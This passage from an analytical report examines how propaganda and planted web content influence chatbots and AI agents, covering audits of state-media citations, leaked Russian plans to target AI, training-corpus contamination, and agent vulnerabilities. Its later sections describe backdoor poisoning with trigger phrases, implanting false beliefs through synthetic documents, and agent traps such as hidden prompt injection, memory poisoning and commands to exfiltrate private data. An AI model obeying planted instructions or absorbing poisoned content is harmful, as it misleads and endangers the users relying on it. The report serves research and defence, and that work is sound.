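The choice of denominator can change a rate just as much. The 34 citations of Pravda sites are 8% of all answers. Nearly all of them came from Copilot, and if all of them had, they would be 33% of Copilot's 104 answers. Copilot and Gemini users would have had very different experiences, neither of which matches the 8% average.

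Chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources more often when questions favoured a pro-Russian view, according to a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that tracks extremism and disinformation. For *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) collected 300 answers about the war in Ukraine from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages. A third of the questions were neutral, a third assumed a pro-Russian view, and a third demanded sources for such a view, often with the user posing as a journalist. The chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources in 11% of answers to the neutral questions, 18% for the slanted ones and 24% for the demands, or nearly 18% overall.

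The rise is unsurprising, because requests for sources that support Russia's position will tend to turn up Russian sources. Not every such citation is a mistake. One of the neutral questions was about the main obstacles to peace, and a good answer might well link to the Russian government's stated position. In one of the worse cases, ChatGPT was asked for a list of Ukrainian war crimes and cited an article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, that an Azerbaijani website had reposted. It did so in Italian, Spanish and German, and placed the article among verified sources. A filter that blocks RT's own address would have missed the copy. Only two links in the whole study led to the Pravda network.

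A broad definition of propaganda can raise the rate further. FDD's *AI Amplified Narratives* (2026) reports state-aligned propaganda in 57% of answers, but it includes Al Jazeera, the Qatari broadcaster, and Anadolu, the Turkish news agency, in that category. Counting Al Jazeera's reports on Gaza as ordinary news would give a much lower figure for the same answers.

In June and August 2026, Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, tested whether chatbots would supply material from sanctioned Russian outlets when asked directly. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok supplied summaries, links and excerpts, Gemini and Mistral's assistant did so after repeated requests, and only Meta AI refused, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). The results bear on whether the companies respect EU sanctions, but they are not evidence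 that the chatbots believe the outlets, since a chatbot can supply material without endorsing it.

An Armenian test from 2026 gives enough detail to show how one set of answers can yield almost any rate. Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan, who worked for the fact-checking unit of the Armenian news outlet CivilNet, describe it in *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia* (2026). They chose seven false or misleading stories that had circulated before the parliamentary election of June 2026. For each story they wrote a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the story was true, and an instruction to play a role, such as a pro-Russian analyst, and argue that the story was true. They put each prompt to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude twice in each of three languages, Armenian, Russian and English. That makes 504 answers, 168 for each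 type of prompt.

One of the stories, spread through faked videos of two rock musicians, was that world-famous artists had criticised the prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. When asked neutrally whether internationally renowned artists had criticised him, the chatbots wrongly said yes in 11 of 24 answers. Neutral questions about the other six stories produced one false answer in total.

| Answers counted | Share that repeated the story |
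|---|---|
| Role-play instructions, all seven stories | 53.3% |
| Neutral questions, the artists story | 45.8% (11 of 24) |
| All 504 answers | about 22% |
| Neutral questions, all seven stories | 7.2% |
| Leading questions, all seven stories | 4.2% |
| Neutral questions, the other six stories | 0.7% (1 of 144) |

Every row describes the same chatbots on the same stories. By choosing different rows, a campaigner could truthfully report that chatbots spread propaganda more than half the time, and a company that they almost never do. The role-play figure measures how readily a chatbot writes propaganda for someone who wants it, not how often it misleads someone who doesn't. The neutral rows are the most relevant to an ordinary user with an ordinary question, and their results depend almost entirely on whether the question is about artists.

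The mix of prompts in an audit is also arbitrary. CivilNet asked the chatbot to play a role in a third of its prompts, but nobody outside the companies knows what share of real conversations include such a request. If it were one in a hundred and the rest were neutral questions, the overall rate would be about 8% instead of 22%. Partly for this reason, Alyukov and colleagues ask AI companies to publish aggregated data on how people use chatbots.

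Even the 11 false answers may not show that the faked videos worked. The answers that Hovhannisyan and colleagues quote name people other than the musicians in the videos, such as the singer Serj Tankian, and the researchers could find no criticism by any of the people named. A chatbot that drew on the fakes would have been more likely to name the musicians in them. The chatbots may instead have guessed that a well-known Armenian-American singer had spoken out. The question is also hard to score, because a single genuine remark by any famous artist would make "yes" correct.

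### Plans for machine readers

In May and June 2026, journalists reported on leaked files from the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow firm that the United States, Britain and the EU have sanctioned for its work on Kremlin disinformation. Baker and Bengani (2026) reviewed 73 files, dated from May 2023 to April 2026, for *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*. The files describe plans to influence both people and chatbots through Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks.

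One proposal was for an Armenian reference site copied from Wikipedia. Editors would add Russia-friendly material to the most-read pages, and the agency expected 5,000 visitors a day within three months. Another plan was for Germany, where the agency said it had already created 200,000 pages. It aimed to edit 100 articles a month with search engines in mind, and to use edited articles to "train" six AI platforms a month. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) describes the German project as a knowledge base that AI would fill by itself.

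The files appear to be genuine. European officials and researchers recognised the style from an earlier leak. Baker and Bengani also used old internet records to confirm that 42 websites shown in the agency's screenshots had existed, almost all of them at a single Russian address. They found three Armenian sites, created in January, with pages copied from Wikipedia. A hosting company suspended the three sites on 9 June.

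So at least one Russian contractor has tried to influence chatbots by publishing reference pages, and the American Sunlight Project's guess about motive looks more plausible than it did in 2025. The contractor's plans are more focused than the Pravda network's indiscriminate copying, and Alyukov and colleagues said they would expect such focus from a campaign aimed at data voids. Katerina Sedova, a former US State Department official whom Baker and Bengani interviewed, worried most about smaller languages, for which AI companies may have too few specialists to spot manipulative sources.

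None of this shows that the plans worked. The files as reported contain targets for pages and visitors but no measurement of a chatbot's answers before and after. The word "train" is also unclear, since an outside firm cannot train ChatGPT and can only publish text that OpenAI might collect. Contractors have reason to impress the officials who pay them, and Alyukov and colleagues had already noted that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. A lawyer for the Wikimedia Foundation doubted that the copies of Wikipedia would last, because such sites rarely attract enough editors to stay up to date. Pashinyan, whom the Armenian campaign opposed, won the election decisively.

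### One sanctioned source and 3,000 answers

In July 2026, the British think tank Demos published *GEO for Geopolitics*, in which Miller, Perry and Devine checked chatbot answers for claims from a single propaganda source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation presents itself as a human rights organisation, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it, and both the EU and the United States have sanctioned it. The researchers took 50 claims from ten of its articles, including one that Ukraine's president was draining the power grid to mine cryptocurrency, and wrote prompts about them in English, German and French.

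They collected 3,000 answers from models made by five companies. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 16.6% of the answers endorsed the foundation's claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without disclosing that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way.

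The middle group consists of answers that lacked context, which aren't necessarily wrong. A model can leave out the sanctions and still be right about the power grid. Adding the first two figures to conclude that nearly half of the answers failed would therefore be misleading. The lower figure is closer to endorsement as defined here, although it also includes answers that presented the claims without endorsing them.

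Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, counts 437 different links through which the models cited the foundation's material. The links were spread over a group of sites that reinforce one another, so one source looked like many, an advantage that a single web page lacks. Link farms manipulated PageRank in a similar way. A search agent that checks a claim by looking for a second site will find one in this group that agrees.

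Miller also reports that 98% of the pages the researchers audited let AI companies' software copy their text without limit, and treats this as a sign that the operation set the pages up for machines. That may be so, but it is hard to know how unusual 98% is without the same figure for ordinary websites.

The choice of models is a bigger problem. Miller calls them frontier models, but they included GPT-4.1 Mini and Mistral Small 3.2, which are small and cheap. OpenAI replied that its model had since been retired and had only been available to developers, never in ChatGPT. Mistral likewise distinguished the raw model from its finished assistant, which has its own checks. The 16.6% figure is therefore weak evidence about the products most people were using in July 2026. It may be more relevant to the many cheap services that other companies build on small models.

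### Chatbots against search engines

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) was one of the few of these audits to compare chatbots with the search engines people would otherwise have used. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, along with its fact-checks. For each story, the researchers wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In mid-July, NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access the 30 questions, while NPR collected search results and AI summaries from search engines and scored everything.

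An answer counted as a debunk only if it opened correctly, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. It counted as muddled if it met only some of these conditions, and as a complete failure if it met none. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

When NPR compared the chatbots with search engines, the chatbots failed less often. The comparison counted only failures to challenge the story at all. A page of search results failed if its only relevant links repeated the falsehood uncritically. This was lenient on the search engines, because one sound link near the bottom was enough to pass, even if nobody would have clicked on it.

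The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both. They debunked the stories more than half the time, but left them unchallenged more often than the ordinary links did. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the stories, while Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of them. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its poor result is based on fewer than 15 summaries. Microsoft replied that its answers were grounded in search results, much as Google had said of AI Overviews after the glue episode in 2024.

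AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at about the same rate as search engines linked to them. The chatbots therefore did better because of how they used the pages. For example, ChatGPT's answer about a petition against Taiwan's president included a note that the number of signatures seemed to come from Chinese state media and had not been audited, whereas a list of links leaves readers to check this themselves.

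Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in its failed answers than in its successful ones. That is only a correlation, and obscure stories could explain it by making both bad sources and wrong answers more likely. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich told NPR about a working paper that similarly found AI tools were wrong more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce. That finding supports the data void explanation with evidence from outside the Pravda dispute.

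A scorer who checked only whether an answer contained a warning would miss some failures. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point and set out the details. Le Point had never reported it; a fake video had imitated the magazine. Meta AI did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation, and NPR did not count the answer as a debunk.

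NPR's three-quarters is higher than the 48.2% that NewsGuard found in March 2025. Chatbots may have improved, but the two tests used different stories and chatbots, and NPR did not ask any chatbot to play a role or write propaganda. Google also objected that the questions were rare and unlike normal use, an objection that applies to nearly every audit of this kind.

Audits are hard to repeat because companies fix the failures that auditors report, though a fix for one question may not help with the next false story. Google had updated some of its responses by the time NPR published, and the questions that NPR passed to Microsoft no longer produced a summary. Such fixes may also have lowered the rate that Alyukov and colleagues found in April 2025 with prompts from NewsGuard's report.

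NPR asked all its questions in English. Maristany de las Casas found little difference between English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, but all five languages have plenty of independent news. Research by the Policy Genome project, covered by Euronews (2026), found that the language of a question affects how likely an answer is to contain disinformation. NPR cites a study in *Nature* in which models described China's government and leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English, and similar patterns appeared for other countries with little media freedom. English-language tests may therefore understate the problem for people who live under those governments.

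## 2023 to 2026: whether planted text enters the models themselves

Some of the false answers that Alyukov and colleagues collected may have come from the chatbots' training data rather than from a web page. A planted article has to get through several steps before it can affect a model's parameters.

### From a crawl to a trained model

The first step is a crawl, in which software follows links and saves copies of web pages. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive that releases about two billion pages roughly every month. A page stays out of the archive if no link leads to it, or if the site's owner asks crawlers to stay away and they comply. Common Crawl saves the code that a web server sends but doesn't run the scripts in it, so any text that a page loads by script is missing from the archive.

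Developers then filter the crawl by sorting pages by language, throwing out text that looks like spam and deleting duplicates. FineWeb, a freely available collection made from Common Crawl in this way, holds more than 15 trillion English tokens (words or pieces of words). Its makers removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, so a page that stays online for years can appear many times.

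In pretraining, the model learns to predict each token in this text from the ones before it, through many small adjustments to its parameters. The effect of a planted page depends partly on what else the text contains about its subject. A huge number of pages would contradict a false claim about the boiling point of water, but perhaps none would contradict one about a new brand of earphones. Finally, developers turn the model into an assistant by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. This can weaken or hide what it learned earlier.

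### Propaganda in Common Crawl

In April 2026, DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* reported a search of Common Crawl for pages from known Russian and Chinese influence operations. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, also tested whether a model had absorbed any of the text. It used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that has been pretrained but not fine-tuned into a chatbot, so it continues whatever text it receives. The researchers gave it the opening of an article and checked whether it produced the rest.

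| Material | In Common Crawl | Reproduced by the model? |
|---|---|---|
| English-language Pravda site | About 40,000 pages by November 2025 | Not testable, as most of it is newer than the model |
| Article by RT on biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| A site run by Doppelgänger, a Russian operation | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | No |
| News pages of Glassbridge, a network run by Chinese PR firms | Many pages, but no article text in those checked | No |
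| Press release from CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster | Readable text | Almost word for word |

The Pravda count had grown from 37 pages a year earlier, but even if all 40,000 pages had come from a single monthly crawl, they would have made up only one in 50,000 of its pages. DFRLab nevertheless expects them to skew answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, where they would form a larger share of the available text. That is plausible, but the audit provides no evidence of it, because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles.

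The two successful tests show that propaganda can get into a model, but they do not identify which copy the model learned from. News sites and press release services republish the same text, so the model may have learned the CGTN release from somewhere other than a Glassbridge site. Reciting an article also does not mean that the model treats it as true, since a base model will recite a novel it has seen often enough. DFRLab did not test whether a chatbot built on this model would tell a user that the story about the laboratories was true.

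Chance and web design seem to have mattered more than the operators' skill. Glassbridge's pages used scripts to load their articles, which kept the text out of the archive. The Doppelgänger pages were readable, but the model could not reproduce them, perhaps because Meta's filters had removed them or because each page appeared too few times.

### How much state media the filters leave in

Filtering and dilution are easier to study in FineWeb because anyone can inspect the finished collection. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart for pages from state media. They defined state media broadly, including independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as government-controlled outlets.

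State media made up 0.36% of the English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Government-controlled outlets' share of those state media pages rose from 39% to 93%. The steepest rise began in late 2024, when the number of pages from independent broadcasters fell several-fold. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to publishers starting to refuse crawlers. A broadcaster that keeps its work out of AI training thus leaves a larger share of the training text to outlets like the Pravda network, whose sites give crawlers a directory of their pages.

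The exact percentages depend on which outlets count as controlled. The researchers applied the 2025 labels to every year, which had just added the American government's broadcasters, including Voice of America, to the controlled group. With the 2022 labels, the rise is from 33% to 82%.

The shares are much higher in some smaller languages. State media supplied 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian ones, and nearly three-fifths of the state media pages in each language came from controlled outlets. The share for Russian was only 1.0%, because so much other Russian text exists. A high share isn't always a sign of propaganda. State media supplied 7.7% of the text in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, all of it from independent broadcasters.

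Li and colleagues put state media at 0.2% of Chinese pages, but counting pages by web address misses copies on other sites. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues instead looked for matching runs of words in CulturaX, another training collection. They found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents, or 3.1 million, overlapped with text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was 24%. State text can therefore make up a much larger share of the documents on subjects a government cares about than of the collection as a whole.

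The most useful part of the *Nature* study that NPR cited is an experiment on cause and effect. Waight and colleagues gave an open model, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, extra pretraining on state-coordinated articles and compared its answers with the original's. After as few as 6,400 articles, the retrained model gave the more pro-government answer to Chinese prompts nearly 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The effect spread to other languages, most strongly to those with writing systems similar to Chinese.

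The researchers then looked for the same pattern in commercial models, whose training data is secret. When given the first half of a distinctive state media phrase, the models completed it 3–10% of the time, at least as often as they completed ordinary web text. Nine people compared the models' Chinese and English answers to the same questions without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, answers in the local language favoured the government more where the press was less free.

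The experiment shows that state media can shift a model's answers, but it trained the model on a concentrated set of articles at the end. In the commercial models, state media is only one possible cause of the more favourable answers in Chinese. Censorship also removes critical writing from the Chinese web, which would have the same effect even if developers deleted every state media article. Either way, a government influences the models by controlling what people publish, without planting anything for machines to find.

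### What 250 documents can do

Researchers have worried for longer about deliberate tampering with training data. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues concluded that outsiders could feasibly alter the public web pages that go into large datasets, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). It was less clear how many pages an attacker would need. Earlier experiments had assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model in the 2025 study, a 0.1% share would have been about 155,000 documents of the kind the researchers used.

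A team that included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 documents through the ordinary training text, designed to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared in its input. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

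The implanted behavior was a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger phrase, rather than a factual belief. The models did not come to assert anything false, and they wrote normally without the trigger. The amount of clean text may have made no difference because ordinary documents don't contain the phrase, so they teach the model nothing that conflicts with the planted response. A false story about the war in Ukraine has to compete with a great deal of other writing about the war, and the number of planted documents needed may well grow with the amount of that writing.

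DFRLab overstates the study by citing it as evidence that 250 documents can compromise the answers of very large and capable models. The documents made models produce gibberish, and the largest of those models had 13 billion parameters, while the model DFRLab tested had 405 billion. DFRLab also writes that the only remedy is to retrain the model from scratch. But when Souly and colleagues gave another model a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

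The result is more worrying for claims about obscure things. The name of a new earphone brand is like a trigger phrase in that hardly anyone else has written about it. A few hundred pages might be enough to make a model associate a claim with that name, though Souly and colleagues did not test this.

### Implanting a false belief on purpose

Safety researchers implant false claims in models, for instance to see how a model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it. Their work shows what it takes to give a model a lasting false belief. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) started with a detailed description of a world in which a false claim was true. They then had a language model write 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, on these documents and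 an equal number of ordinary web pages.

They did this separately for 24 claims of four kinds. Some described events after the model's knowledge cutoff (the date its training data ends), such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others described events before the cutoff. The third kind were plausible technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. The fourth kind contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

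The models also applied the false claims in tasks that didn't ask about them directly. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the wrong temperature when it wrote software for an oven. Most of the beliefs persisted after the researchers told the models that they had been trained on something false, and after a second model argued against the claim for four turns. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, a model built to reason before answering, longer reasoning made almost no difference. The model would mention that most recipes use 350°F but still choose 450°F.

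The claims about basic science were the hardest to implant. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text containing it. The researchers also tested the models with probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to distinguish true statements from false ones. In the strictest test, the probes detected most of the implanted claims but missed all of those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. Recent, plausible claims took hold most completely. The model had read little or nothing about their subjects, which left it with the same weakness as a data void.

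Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents implanted a claim much better than paraphrases of one text did. If this also holds for pretraining, mass copying of the kind the Pravda network does may be better at making a model recite an article than believe it. The reference sites and fake think tanks proposed in leaked Russian plans would supply more variety. But no propagandist can match the experiment's conditions, in which half of the final training text supported the claim and no one had filtered it.

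The experiments also tested putting the false claim in the prompt, which takes fewer resources than training. Llama used the claim in its work, but often dropped it when challenged. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to fix this by training a small model on thousands of false facts, each placed in a marked part of the prompt, so that it would accept any new fact placed there. Before this training, the model accepted such facts but almost always named the prompt as its source. Afterwards, it more often stated them as its own knowledge. It still abandoned them more readily when a user expressed doubt than did models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

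### When a page contradicts the model

A claim in the parameters thus withstands argument better than a claim in the prompt, but when the two conflict and nobody argues, the model usually follows the prompt. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 questions, mostly about films and books, and put a one-sentence false answer before each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. GPT-5.5 had answered 62.0% of the questions correctly with no text supplied, so it must have changed nearly all of those correct answers.

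Two changes made the models less likely to adopt the false answer. When Claude and GPT-5.5 had already answered in an earlier turn, they switched to the false answer about 85% of the time overall and a little over 70% for the most famous subjects. Changing the wording of the request had a much larger effect. On 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata told the models to use their own knowledge because the text might contain errors. GPT-5.5 then followed the text in 6% of cases and Claude in 8%, but DeepSeek V3 still followed it in 71%.

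Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, tested whether asking a model to check what it reads helps. They wrote a true and a false news-style passage for each of 3,629 questions about events, some before the models' cutoffs and some after. In one condition, they told the model to weigh the passage against its own knowledge and give the answer it believed. In another, they told it to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, and then either answer from the passage or decline. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer.

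| Model | Older events: weigh (%) | Older events: check (%) | Newer events: weigh (%) | Newer events: check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9 | 86.8 | 93.4 | 89.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8 | 86.8 | 88.8 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1 | 91.6 | 94.1 | 94.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7 | 74.8 | 92.0 | 91.2 |
| o4-mini | 33.9 | 87.0 | 80.5 | 94.2 |

Telling the models to check the passage made every one of them worse on older events, where they often knew the right answer. They were told to check whether the passage was relevant and consistent, and a well-written false passage is both. They were also told to give the passage priority over their own knowledge. When Lai and Huang instead warned the models that the passage might mislead and told them to put their own knowledge first, the models recovered between 82.5% and 98.9% of the correct answers they had lost because of the check. They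 still used true passages about older events as well as they had before.

The warning helps much less with questions about recent events, because the model has little knowledge of them. Even with the warning, o4-mini adopted 75.2% of the false answers on the newest questions. Each model received only one passage at a time, without a source, so a search agent that can compare several sites may do better.

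Results vary a good deal with the set-up. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, a model with no special method gave a wrong answer for only 20% of the false texts when it knew the right one. A technique that pushes models toward the supplied text raised this to 70%. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) argues against any fixed rule about which side should win, and treats the choice as a matter of probability:

odds that the page is right = odds that pages are right in such disagreements × strength of the evidence for this page over the model's answer

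Suppose an agent is checking shop prices and, to use invented numbers, the page is right in nine out of ten disagreements because the model's information is old. The odds that the page is right start at 9 to 1. If the evidence favours the model's answer by 3 to 1, those odds fall to 3 to 1, and the agent should still believe the page. If half of the conflicting pages on a subject are false, the odds start at 1 to 1. The same evidence lowers them to 1 to 3, so the agent should keep its own answer. To apply the formula, a developer has to know how often conflicting pages on a subject are wrong, and anyone who fills a data void with false pages changes that number without telling the developer.

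## Early 2026: the question is asked about agents that act

Most of the systems that researchers had tested by 2025 wrote an answer and left the user to decide what to do with it. An agent that shops or trades can go straight from a false page to a purchase. In March 2026, Franklin, Tomašev and three colleagues at Google DeepMind published *AI Agent Traps*, a survey of the ways web content can mislead such agents. The paper ends by shifting attention from the contents of the web to "what our most powerful tools will be made to believe".

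They define an agent trap as content engineered to misdirect or exploit a visiting AI agent. The term had appeared three months earlier in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), where it meant a form of prompt injection in which someone plants text in a shared source to get a model to break its safety rules. The newer definition also covers pages that contain no instructions. It still covers only deliberate traps, so it excludes content that misleads AI by accident, such as the joke about glue on pizza.

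| Class of trap | Target | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Hides instructions in parts of a page that software reads and people don't see |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Steers a conclusion with slanted or persuasive text |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | Plants misleading text in stores that the agent consults later |
| Behavioural control | Action | Commands the agent, for example to send private data to the attacker |
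| Systemic | Groups of agents | Sets off harmful behaviour among agents that react to the same signal or to one another |
| Human-in-the-loop | The person in charge | Uses the agent's output to mislead whoever approves its work |

Content injection and behavioural control are mostly prompt injection, whereas semantic manipulation, cognitive state and systemic traps can work through bad evidence.

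### Slanted wording, planted memories and crowds of agents

A semantic trap may contain no false sentences. A seller might call its earphones "the industry-standard solution", and an agent that summarises several pages may carry that tone into its answer. Franklin and colleagues cite experiments in which irrelevant wording shifted what models did. In one, including the word "more" or "less" in logically equivalent maths problems pushed models' answers in that direction. In another, models judged the same text differently when researchers changed the author's name. Shopping agents that had read distressing stories chose less nutritious groceries.

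None of this shows that a seller can reliably win a recommendation through tone, and some evidence suggests otherwise. Wan and colleagues found that making a page more neutral did little to change which side a model took, and making text sound more authoritative was one of the less effective edits in the original GEO experiments.

Franklin and colleagues also describe what they call persona hyperstition, which concerns what a model believes about itself. If enough people online describe a chatbot as having a certain personality, those descriptions reach the model through search or training, the model behaves accordingly, and people write about that too. They think this arguably affected how Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, identified itself in July 2025. They offer no test that rules out other explanations.

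For the poisoning of knowledge bases, they rely partly on Zou and colleagues, who found that planting five passages among millions was usually enough to change an answer. Such passages can enter through public web pages or through a company's shared files, such as an internal wiki that an agent indexes automatically. Getting an agent to read a false page is probably much easier in a wiki, where the page competes with far fewer others than on the open web.

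An attacker can plant a harmless-looking note in an agent's memory that misleads the agent only when a later task retrieves it. In one test, attacks of this kind succeeded more than 80% of the time with less than 0.1% of the data poisoned, according to DAIR.AI's summary of *AI Agent Traps*. The researchers in that test put the records into memory themselves, and the later request had to contain a trigger they had chosen. Another team planted the records without direct access to the memory, through a series of interactions with the agent.

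Systemic traps rely on agents being alike. Many agents run on similar models, so a fabricated financial report that convinces one trading agent might convince thousands, and the price would fall as they all sold. Agents that never read the report could then treat the falling price as news and sell too. Franklin and colleagues compare this to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when one large automated sell order set off a spiral of trading among other programs. The crash shows that automated traders can amplify a shock, but the trigger Franklin and colleagues describe was a real order, not a false report.

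An attacker can also fake agreement within a group. In one experiment, simulated agents posing as independent voices pushed other agents toward a wrong consensus.

According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*, Matija Franklin wrote on X that the attacks "aren't theoretical" and that every type has a documented proof of concept. The paper is more cautious, describing systemic and human-in-the-loop traps as "more theoretical" and one kind of systemic trap, which spreads harmless-looking fragments across several sources, as "currently more hypothetical". Both can be true, because a proof of concept may cover only part of a trap. Researchers have shown a manipulated image spreading from agent to agent through a simulated population, but the paper cites no case of a planted report causing a sell-off among AI agents.

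Even the better-tested traps can sound worse in summary. The paper cites a benchmark in which injected instructions partly took over agents in up to 86% of scenarios, but adds that attackers fully reached their goals much less often. DAIR.AI's summary gives only the 86% figure. Many of the trap categories still have no standard benchmark, so nobody knows how well the agents people use would resist them.

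Agents can also fail without believing anything false. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) describes more than 11,000 runs with five agents. Most of the agents got stuck in navigation loops in nearly every run and wasted half of their allowed steps. The few agents that resisted false content still got stuck at high rates.

### Who reads the web now

The claim that the question has shifted rests on a four-step argument: people see fewer sources for themselves, AI systems choose and weigh the sources instead, publishers therefore write for those systems, and the systems act on what they conclude.

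Evidence for the first step comes mostly from companies with something to sell. Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for more than 20% of the web, offers publishers tools to charge AI companies for access. In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Cloudflare employees Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear write that people spend only 15 minutes of every hour of online searching on the open web. They attribute their data to Cloudflare's traffic records and a presentation to investors, but don't explain how the 15-minute figure was measured. They also report that human traffic to some heavily crawled kinds of website fell by as much as 40% in under a year. Salesforce, which sells software to retailers, found that the rate at which shoppers discovered products through traditional search fell by 15% between August 2025 and May 2026.

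The direction is probably right, but the size of the change is uncertain. Southern's *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* (2026) describes an industry report that put AI use at 76 billion sessions a month and dropped its comparison with search engines because a reliable one was no longer possible. Fewer visits by people also don't have to mean that fewer sources are used. An agent may draw on eight pages about earphones where a shopper would have opened three, though she would read none of the eight.

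Estimates of the share of web traffic that comes from machines range from more than half to a fraction of a percent, because they count different things. The highest figure, in Osmonbekov's *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (2026), is Cloudflare's count of web page requests from all kinds of bots. It includes scrapers and search engine crawlers, which were common long before chatbots, as an IBM engineer points out in IBM's *The web's top user?*. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) reports a lower bot share, from Cloudflare's figures for all web traffic.

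In *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (2026), Jason Packer, who runs a service that detects bots and agents, counted only AI assistants that open a site in a real browser and can act there for a user. DataDome, another detection firm, compared such agents with all AI software on its network, including the crawlers that collect training data. Its figures appear in Pogorelec's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026).

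| What the figure counts | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All bots, among page requests on Cloudflare's network, June 2026 | 57.5% | Osmonbekov |
| All bots, among all web traffic, June 2026 | 35.2% | TechnologyChecker |
| Bots, among 9.8 million visitors with script-running browsers, November 2026 | 44% | Packer |
| AI agents acting for a user, among the same visitors | 0.2% | Packer |
| Browser agents in September 2026, against an average month's AI requests that quarter | about 0.7% | Calculated from Pogorelec |

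The top row is too broad for studying what AI systems will believe, since most of those bots aren't answering anyone's question. The 0.2% figure is too narrow because it leaves out every system that reads through a search index, a stored copy or a plain request for text. People who ask a chatbot to compare products mostly depend on those systems.

The number of requests is also a poor measure of influence. Another IBM engineer estimates that one question to a research agent can set off about 20 searches, so counting requests exaggerates the number of people involved. But a search service can also copy a page once and use it in any number of answers without visiting it again. Weiss and colleagues put the number of regular generative AI users at 2.5 billion, but that figure doesn't separate people who use it to research something on the web from those who don't.

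### From choosing sources to acting on them

The second step is true of any search agent, since its job is to choose and weigh sources. Rijo's *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (2026) reports that Meta and OpenAI sent 89% of all agent requests to websites protected by the security firm HUMAN in October 2026. A weakness in how either company's systems judge pages would therefore affect a large share of the people who use agents. Machine judgment isn't necessarily worse, however. In NPR's test, chatbots left fewer false stories unchallenged than search results did.

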